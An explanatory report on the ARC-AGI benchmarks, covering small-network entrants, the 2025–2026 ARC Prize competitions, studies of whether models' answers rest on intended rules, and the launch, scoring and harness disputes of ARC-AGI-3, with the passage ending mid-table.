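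Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles raise a different doubt about the test. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters, millions of times fewer than a large language model, and no training before it sees a puzzle. It starts each one from random values and spends about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card looking for the puzzle's shortest description. The idea is that a short description that reproduces the demonstrations has probably captured the rule. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and revises its answer up to 16 times, scored 45 percent and 8 percent.

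Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. It scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o and 21 percent for o1-preview. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 7 percent. Vakde notes that the training tasks contain every concept needed to solve the evaluation tasks. This is one reason such a network can do well, and it is consistent with ARC Prize's concern that the two sets of tasks are too similar.

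Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules with the help of hand-written pattern detectors and uses no neural network. It solved 13 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute-force search, and the 2020 winner's program solved almost none of its tasks, but better-guided search evidently still works on some of them.

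None of these systems can write a sentence or follow an instruction, so a moderate ARC score can't by itself show that a system is generally intelligent. Low scores are also inconclusive. GPT-4o did worse than a network with a few million parameters, which suggests, as does Bober-Irizar's finding about large grids, that not all of its failures came from poor reasoning.

Chollet's own definition of intelligence suggests a more favourable reading, since CompressARC has no experience beyond the puzzle it is solving. On these puzzles, it might count as more intelligent than a language model trained on trillions of words. However, its designers built in some knowledge of how grids work, which the formula would count against it. The definition also depends on the range of tasks considered, and over a wide range the small networks would score close to zero.

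In 2025 the tiny networks scored between 4 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, close to the level that ARC Prize treats as noise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. A score in the thirties is therefore no longer much evidence of general ability. The case for general ability is stronger for the models above 80 percent, mainly because they can also do many other things.

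### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Commercial models can't enter ARC Prize's own competition. Each entry has to solve 240 hidden tasks, half semi-private and half private, in 12 hours on four modest graphics processors with no internet access. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that these limits allow Qwen3.8-27B about 62,000 tokens for each test grid. That is roughly the length of one o3-preview attempt, so there isn't room for a second attempt of that length.

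The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent on the private tasks, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53 percent and MindsAI with 12.64 percent. All three teams relied on methods from the year before, such as test-time training, and NVARC also made heavy use of generated puzzles. No team came near the 85 percent needed for the $700,000 grand prize.

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85 percent. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent on the private tasks. Faisal reports that the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus and that all winning solutions are open source. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

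*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same model with which Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.7 percent. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle independently, writing and testing programs in separate workspaces. A refiner step then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

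Much of the work went into fitting a large model onto small hardware. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the rest at lower precision and retrained the model to recover lost accuracy. Nguyen and Trinh also cut the number of experts in each layer, from 512 to 296, which freed memory for working on more puzzles at once. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

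This entry is close to the hybrid that Chollet predicted in June 2024, but it does not show that explicit programs are necessary. ARC Prize measured a score of 42.4 percent for Qwen3.8-27B on its own. Nguyen and Trinh reached only 44.0 percent with the same model after adding a program check and careful scheduling, though they had to work within the competition's time limit.

The competition is also the best answer to the objection that high scores depend on huge spending or on leaked tasks. The winning score rose from 24 to 91 percent with the same hardware and time limit in both years, and no company could have trained a model on the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues had thought in January that closing the efficiency gap would take new science, but four teams closed it, and the two papers describe mostly engineering. However, the teams started from much better open models than those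 of 2025, and the competition's computing budget does not include the computing used to train them.

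## Whether correct answers come from the intended rule

High scores on ARC don't show whether a model solved the puzzles by abstraction, a question Mitchell raised about o3 in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. The model may instead have used a shortcut, a rule that happens to give right answers on the test but has little to do with the concept behind the puzzle. A shortcut can fail when the puzzle changes in a way that a person would hardly notice.

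### Breakout with a raised paddle

Mitchell's example was Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. A trained network had trouble when the paddle was raised slightly, and she inferred that such a network never learns what a paddle, a ball or a brick is, only which move to make for each arrangement of pixels.

The experiment comes from *Schema Networks* (2017). A network trained on the ordinary game averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle, while a program that learned explicit rules about objects averaged 41. The paper does not report the network's score on the ordinary game, so its figures don't show how far the score fell. But in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), a network of the same type scored over 400 on the ordinary game and at most 3 on altered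 versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, found that game-playing networks get much worse even when their games become simpler, while people do not.

A network that learns a single game from scratch is very different from a language model, so the Breakout example is no evidence that o3 used shortcuts. But it does suggest checking for them by keeping the concept the same and changing the details.

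### Grading the rules on ConceptARC

Mitchell's group had built ConceptARC for this purpose. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids. The puzzles are easier than ARC's. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives early scores of 91 percent for people and 25 percent for GPT-4.

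In 2025 Beger and colleagues, a group that includes Mitchell, asked reasoning models for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the answer. They presented the grids either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. They tested o3 at low and medium effort, and gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a reasoning budget roughly equal to medium. They also ran every setting with and without Python. These are the percentages of right grids, with one attempt at each:

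| Model | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 67.9 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People, who saw coloured grids, got 73 percent right on their first attempt. The earlier figure of 91 percent probably allowed them more attempts. On text, o3 at medium effort scored slightly above the 73 percent. On images, all the models did badly, and only access to Python helped o3 much, probably because it let the model use image-processing software.

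The researchers then compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. They called a rule unintended if it was correct for the puzzle but missed the abstraction. One person graded each rule, a second reviewed the grade, and the team discussed any disagreement. In a separate check, four people graded 192 rules independently, and pairs of graders agreed 85 percent of the time on average.

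This is how the rules behind right answers turned out, for people and for the models at medium effort with text and Python:

| Stated rule | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Wrong | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 18.8% |

About 27 percent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7 percent of people's. The human figure is uncertain because many people gave no usable rule. It would rise to 26 percent, almost the same as o3's, if all of those people had used shortcuts or made mistakes, but that is unlikely. Excluding them gives 9 percent. People probably relied on the intended concepts more often than o3, but the size of the difference is unclear from the data.

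### A right answer from an unintended rule

o3 used a shortcut on one of the puzzles about "above and below". Here is a smaller puzzle that works in a similar way, with digits for colours and 0 for black:

```
Demonstration 1
0 2 0        0 5 0
0 2 0   ->   0 5 0
0 5 0        0 5 0
0 2 0        0 2 0

Demonstration 2
0 0 3        0 0 8
0 0 8   ->   0 0 8
0 0 3        0 0 3
0 0 3        0 0 3

Test input
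0 4 0
0 4 0
0 7 0
0 4 0
```

The intended rule is that one cell in the bar differs in colour from the rest, and the cells above it take its colour. o3's rule extends the colour with the highest number upward over the other colour. Both rules fit the two demonstrations because the differing cell has the higher number in each. They also give the same test answer, a bar of 7, 7, 7, 4 from top to bottom.

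Now suppose the bar in the test has colour 6 and the odd cell has colour 1. The intended rule gives 1, 1, 1, 6. o3's rule starts from the 6 at the bottom, paints over the 1 above it and leaves a bar of four 6s.

People who see coloured squares can't take this shortcut, because colours have no numerical order. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw only digits, but this has not been tested. Other shortcuts did not involve digits. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, for example, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked for that puzzle but would fail on close variants.

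To see how much the digits matter on ARC itself, the group replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation tasks. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers think the model had overfitted to the digit format by training on ARC tasks. Punctuation may also be harder for a model to read as a grid. GPT-5.2 still kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so shortcuts that rely on the digits can't explain most of that score.

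### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

Accuracy can also understate a model's ability to abstract. On images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the test grids but drew only 29 percent of the grids correctly. The next table compares the two rates at medium effort, with Python enabled. The rule rates count every intended rule, whether or not the grid was correct. For text, they combine the group's separate figures for correct and incorrect grids.

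| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

On text tasks, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. o3's accuracy was 21 points higher than Claude's, but it found the intended rule no more often. On image tasks, accuracy understated how often all three models found the rule. The graders found visual errors, such as a misjudged grid size or a misplaced object, in 49 percent of o3's image answers and 77 percent of Gemini's.

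Models can misread text grids too. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Bober-Irizar sorted the 400 public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3-preview struggled above about 512 cells, while o3-preview could handle perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,000 cells, between those two limits, which fits his suggestion that o3-preview had crossed a threshold. o3-preview did better than the average online worker on small tasks and worse on the largest.

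Larger puzzles might also need more reasoning, which is why Bober-Irizar's test with enlarged puzzles matters. He doubled every row and column in 39 tasks that o1-mini had solved, and the model still solved eight of them. He had no access to o3, so he could not check whether it had the same weakness.

The text format explains much of this. A model receives the grid as one long sequence, in which cells from the same object may be 60 tokens apart. It then has to write out the answer without an error. A model that gets each cell right 99.9 percent of the time will complete a 10 by 10 grid perfectly in 90 percent of attempts, but a 30 by 30 grid in only 41 percent. In several failures, o3-preview clearly took the right approach but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

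Images keep the grid's layout, but Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that models can misread cells because they divide an image into patches whose size doesn't match the grid.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate errors in reading the pictures from errors in working out the rule. They had a model describe each picture in words separately, so that it could not yet compare them to find the rule. The model then solved the puzzle using the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-like puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8 to 20 percent. When GPT-4o attempted a sample of 50 puzzles without descriptions, the researchers traced 39 of its 44 errors to misreading the pictures.

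That method probably exaggerates the role of perception, because the researchers attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A model that misread a grid might have missed the rule even if it had read the grid correctly. On another set of puzzles, the descriptions cut perception errors from 32 to 13, but errors in working out the rule rose from 5 to 12. GPT-4o, by then an old model, still failed four-fifths of Mini-ARC with the descriptions.

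The boundary between perception and concepts is blurry. Wang and colleagues say that recognizing that some cells form one object is perception, but objects are also the kind of concept Mitchell thought the Breakout network lacked.

### From the stated rule to the rule used

A model's stated rule, like its chain of thought, may not describe how the model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule at least matched the grid the model drew. It did in over 92 percent of cases for every model, on both text and images.

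A match between the model's reported rule and its grid is good evidence that the model used the rule when the grid is wrong, because a rule that predicts a particular mistake probably helped cause it. A match is much weaker evidence when the grid is right. In the puzzle with the coloured bars, the intended rule and the shortcut give the same answer, so the model could have used one and reported the other, and the grid would still match.

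The stated rules also varied from run to run. The group gave each model 48 of the test grids three times. The overall rates hardly changed, but a model's rule for a given grid received the same grade in all three runs only about 55 percent of the time. One answer is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has the abstraction for a particular puzzle.

### Tests on models of 2026

Beger and colleagues did not grade the rules of newer models. The closest follow-up is *PotARCin*, in which Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether models could use the same rule in five other ways. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, make up a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

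GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right output grid for 84 to 89 percent of the 400 training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but passed all five other tests on only 38 to 58 percent. The models also ranked differently on the five tests than on output grids. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest output-grid score, 63 percent, but passed all five tests on 39 percent of tasks, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 73 percent and passed all five on 21 percent. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tests on more than 8 percent.

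Passing all five tests is hard, though, because a model that passes each one 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 44 percent of the time. The researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort and did not measure how well ordinary people do on the five tests, so the results can't show that models do worse than people.

Much of the failure also looks like inconsistency between attempts. On 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had passed every test, it failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when given the five different tests again, and in 20.2 percent when given a single test five times. Testing different uses of a rule finds extra failures, but repetition alone finds most of them.

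The researchers put more weight on contradictions. When a model had written a correct program for the rule, only 21 percent of its mistakes on the other tests of ARC-AGI-1 tasks were consistent with that program. So most mistakes did not come from steadily applying a different rule that also fitted the examples. But each test was in a new conversation, where the model could not see its program. Stated rules often changed between runs in the ConceptARC study, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time.

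*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently. The researchers generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three, and gave them to eight models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. A shortcut that works for some grids would produce this pattern, but so would occasional mistakes in drawing the answers.

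The counting results show how much the form of the answer matters. On the original ConceptARC, where the answer to a counting puzzle is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 80 percent and people scored 61 percent. In the new puzzles, solvers have to draw the count as bars or stripes over the original grid, and Qwen scored 33 percent on counting, its lowest score for any concept. The two scores come from different models, but Mondorf and colleagues also suspect that the new format is harder, so a low score on counting puzzles is weak evidence that a model can't count.

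They also examined Qwen's internal activity while it read the demonstrations. Puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced more similar activity than puzzles that did not. In the middle layers, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. For ConceptARC's own concepts, the figure was about 65 percent. This suggests that the model forms abstractions that hold across very different grids, though not mainly the ones the designers intended. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these abstractions to produce its answers.

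Mitchell had also wanted to see the same concepts tested outside ARC, which neither set of new puzzles does. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, at least moves beyond single answers, because a player has to use what it learns on one level of a game in the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game whose first level Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level could be finished despite that mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

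## ARC-AGI-3 and the first scores below 1 percent

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when the best models had passed 80 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The new version consists of 135 small video games without instructions, and Chollet and colleagues called it the first major change of format since 2019. All leading models scored below 1 percent at launch.

### Why ARC Prize switched to games

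The grid puzzles had proved easier to prepare for than their designers intended. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes one way to prepare. A model writes new puzzles in the style of ARC and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles, until most hidden puzzles resemble one the model has already solved. ARC Prize believed this had happened with both earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it again cited the colour names in Gemini's reasoning.

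This time ARC Prize published only 25 of the games. The other 110, split equally between the semi-private and private sets, are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. To check that two games were distinct, the developers asked whether one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate programs. A company could still generate practice games, but it has fewer examples to imitate.

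ARC Prize also wanted to test abilities that a puzzle can't. A puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start, whereas a player has to go and find it. Greg Kamradt called the switch the obvious choice in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, because "reality is interactive". The technical paper names four abilities:

- exploration, or acting in order to get information
- modelling, or turning what one has seen into a general account of how the game works
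- goal-setting, or working out what to aim for when nobody has said
- planning and execution, or choosing a series of actions and changing course when it fails

The earlier versions already tested modelling. The clearest additions in ARC-AGI-3 are exploration and goal-setting, because every earlier grid puzzle had the same goal and came with demonstrations.

### One game from the player's side

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Models are told that they are playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

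In a game called cd82, the player sees a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. After a few tries, an attentive player notices that the container's position determines which side gets the new colour, and realises that the pattern is the target. To win, the player turns the container to the right position before each dip until it matches the pattern.

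The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, as late as July, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had finished any level of cd82 beyond the first.

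### Counting actions

ARC Prize tried out three games in public in July 2025 and held a competition on three hidden ones (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025). The winner, a small neural network, learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up kept a map of the situations it had visited. Both searched for a win by exploring as many possibilities as they could. A score that counted only wins would reward that kind of search, so ARC Prize also counts actions. Every key press or click in the game counts as an action, but time spent thinking does not count.

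For each level that a model finishes, the paper gives the formula

level score = (baseline actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The baseline comes from human players. An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has six levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. A model finishes level 1 in 20 actions and level 2 in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1 and 0.25, and the weights add up to 21, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 7 percent. Other ways of playing the same game give these scores:

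| What the model does | Game score |
|---|---|
| Finishes all six levels in 20 actions each | 100% |
| Finishes all six levels in 40 actions each | 25% |
| Finishes all six levels in 90 actions each | 4.9% |
| Finishes only level 1, in 20 actions | 4.8% |
| Finishes only level 1, in 90 actions | 0.2% |

A model that solves the first level slowly therefore gets almost no credit for it. On launch day, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3* objected that a score of 5 percent could mean solving a tiny fraction of the levels or solving all of them inefficiently. The table supports this objection, and the ambiguity is a defect in a score meant for the public.

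But the defect doesn't explain the launch scores. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as people need. A model that finishes every level of a game within that limit scores at least about 4 percent on the game, so a model that averaged 0.37 percent can't have finished more than about a tenth of the games.

Critics also disliked the squaring. ARC Prize squares the ratio because otherwise a model using twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which it considered too generous. Chollet replied on Hacker News that the formula was "pretty standard" and came from a measure used in robot navigation. But that measure doesn't square the ratio, so ARC Prize added the harshest part of the formula itself.

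Another complaint concerned the limit on actions. Chollet said it made basically no difference to the scores and existed only because the runs were so expensive. He is right about any single level, because a model that needs more than five times the baseline number of actions would score less than 4 percent on it anyway. But players must finish the levels in order, and later levels count for more. A model that explores slowly on level 1 but would have played well afterward could be stopped there and lose much of its score. The paper itself says the limit may lower scores somewhat.

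### The people behind the 100 percent

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The AI score was GPT-5.4's, although the technical paper lists a slightly higher one for Gemini. The human figure does not mean that the average person scored 100 percent.

ARC Prize recruited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished, and nobody told them the study was related to AI. Each person had one attempt at a game, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and revised or dropped the rest. The claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games therefore follows from how ARC Prize selected them, as it did for ARC-AGI-2.

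ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April, gives the results for the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 12 people who tried another did, and only two of 14 finished a third. The hidden games are harder, so the success rate on them was probably lower.

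At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who tried it. A critic who posts on X as scaling01, quoted in the Hacker News thread, pointed out that a system that played like a typical person would score far below 100 percent, and roughly estimated the median person's score at 27 percent. Chollet answered that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, and that even the best used far more actions than necessary. He thought most Hacker News readers would comfortably beat the baseline.

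Three weeks after the launch, ARC Prize changed the scoring rule. The baseline became the median player's performance on each level, and a model could earn up to 115 percent on one level to offset a lower score on another. ARC Prize explained that an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline unreachable on at least one level, and that under the old rule a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 percent. It estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

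That dealt with the most obvious unfairness, but the median covers only people who finished the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* says that if four players complete a level, the third-fastest sets the baseline. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between 100 percent for people and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

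One Hacker News commenter asked what a tester picked at random would score. The published data allow an estimate for a seven-level game called ka59. Of its ten players, three finished the game, one completed six levels, one completed five, two completed one, and three completed none. Even if they had all matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 44 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2 percent on the same game.

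The p-hacking charge therefore applies more to the slogan than to the test. ARC Prize exaggerated the gap between people and models by comparing the best that people achieved as a group with a single model's average, but a fair comparison would still have shown a large gap. In the public game vc33, six of ten people finished all seven levels, while Push to Talk reported that no general commercial model had finished even the first.

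### What the replays showed

These are the scores on the 55 semi-private games, the last two from after the rule change:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.25% |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% |

The differences between these scores mean little. In a six-level game, finishing the first level at the baseline speed adds about 0.09 points to the total, so GPT-5.5's score equals finishing about five easy levels and Opus 4.7's about two.

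On 1 May, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The replays recorded the models' moves and stated reasoning. ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare the replays with these strategies, and people then checked the findings. The analysis describes three patterns of failure.

In the most common failure, the model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had found that another key applied paint. It never combined the two actions to reproduce the target, and it scored zero.

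Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about combining keys, was Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. In other replays, models mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. Kamradt said the models clung to such theories.

Finally, a model could win a level without learning how the game worked. Opus did this in ka59, where it misinterpreted clicking as teleporting its character. It failed differently in ar25, a game about mirrored movement. It identified the mirroring by its fourth move and finished level 1. In level 2, it didn't discover that the mirror's axis could move until step 227, and then it invented rules about punching holes. It scored 0.15 percent for the game, which implies, under the scoring formula, that it used about four times as many actions on level 1 as the median player.

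GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirroring in ar25 but kept considering other explanations, including Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi, without settling on one. ARC Prize said that Opus committed to wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any.

This evidence is useful but consists of selected cases, and ARC Prize did not report how often each failure occurred. It also took GPT-5.5's reasoning from separate runs that prompted the model to explain itself, because the model did not return its reasoning in the standard test. Stated reasoning may be misleading, though in ka59, Opus's moves fit the theory it described.

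Some of the models' failures may have started with trouble reading the screen. People saw a coloured picture, while the models received a text grid of 4,096 cells. The largest ARC puzzle grid had less than a quarter as many. A Hacker News commenter compared eyesight to a tool that only the humans had. Chollet joked that ARC Prize could restrict the test to robots that came to the test centre and used a keyboard, mouse and screen.

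The technical paper rejects perception as the main problem, because a model that failed a game could play it very well from the same grids when given better software. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the software, from researchers at Duke University, let the model run Python on earlier screens, which may have made up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) later argued that perception, not planning, determines results on the test.

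### How sceptics read the scores

Shortly before the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI." He was answering a question about whether AI could build a billion-dollar company, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026). ARC Prize used its test to argue the opposite. Kamradt made what he called a falsifiable claim that AGI does not exist yet, because people can solve these games and AI can't.

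Chollet used the same standard to defend testing models without software tailored to the games. "If it's AGI, it doesn't need human intervention to adapt to a new task," he wrote on Hacker News. Kamradt thought the models did badly because companies had trained them heavily for programming, and they struggled with anything unfamiliar. This fits the view Chollet and colleagues reached in January, that AI can reason within subjects its training covers well but not far beyond them.

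ARC Prize's findings also fit Marcus's argument that AI needs explicit internal models of how the world works. The replays showed systems that observed single effects but failed to build such a model from them. Marcus writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade.

All this was a reasonable reading of what the models could do that spring, at least under ARC Prize's conditions. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, went further in an email to Push to Talk, stressing that he was speaking for himself. He rejected the idea that scale is all AI needs and said that current systems only regurgitate and recombine information. He believed that only "a completely new paradigm" would master the test, and that a big company could not get there just by spending more money and using more computing power. The new paradigm,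 he thought, probably would not owe its success to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

The low scores were out of date within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, a result that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still called scandalous. On 3 September, little more than five months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in its standard test. Donkers had thought there was a real chance that an unknown developer would solve the test with a new architecture. The September score came instead from one of the biggest AI companies, which has not disclosed enough about the model to show whether its architecture is new.

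## The dispute over test software on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 semi-private games. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test and 99.9 percent when ARC Prize put different software between the model and the games. People disagreed about whether the extra 37 points should be credited to the model or to the software.

### What a harness does

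A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each new screen and passes the model's chosen action to the game. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the harness's designers can show the screen as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a record of what just changed. They also decide what the model remembers, which tools it has and how often to call it.

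A designer who knows the games can do much of the player's work this way. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it said its official leaderboard would discount systems prepared for the test, including those whose developers had seen the particular games, trained a model on similar ones, or written game strategies into the harness. ARC Prize counted even a hand-picked set of tools as human help. Its own test gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and it set up a separate community leaderboard for everything else.

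ARC Prize backed this policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 percent with the Duke harness. In bp35, the model scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But tr87 was not one of the three games, so the gain there does seem to have carried over. The two results show only that a harness can help a lot with one game and not at all with another.

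ARC Prize also expected the most general ideas to move from external harnesses into the models. Its example was chain of thought, which began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3 and was later built into o1. This makes it hard to separate the harness from the model when a company already ships a general technique with its model.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. On 29 July OpenAI attributed the low score to the harness, which it said kept causing the model to lose earlier information.

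After every move, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning but kept its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at roughly one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, so even a model that played as efficiently as a person could lose its record of the start of that level before finishing it.

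In the game cd82, for example, a player dips a container in paint. On its fifth move, the model might work out that the container's position determines which side gets the colour, but reply only with the next key to press. On the sixth move, it would have only the screens and key presses, and would have to work out the rule again. By the fiftieth, the screens that revealed the rule would be gone too.

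OpenAI changed two settings to match ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a history that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both enabled, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of the game cd82.

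This is good evidence that the original score understated what Sol could do, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on games that ARC Prize never uses for official scores. The result also can't be converted into a score on the hidden games. ARC Prize had described the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, which fits Sol's official scores, though its current testing policy describes the public set as harder. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, so even with its memory restored, Sol played worse than most comparisons with "human level" would require.

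Five days before OpenAI's post, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported an official score of 30.2 percent for another company's model, Opus 5, about four times Sol's. Opus 5 may have been better at the games. It may also have included more of its plans in its visible replies, in which case discarding its private reasoning would have hurt it less.

### Memory and instructions

OpenAI's settings contain no information about the games. Other developers gave the same model more help, and reported these scores on the same 25 games:

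| Software used with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard test | 13.3% |
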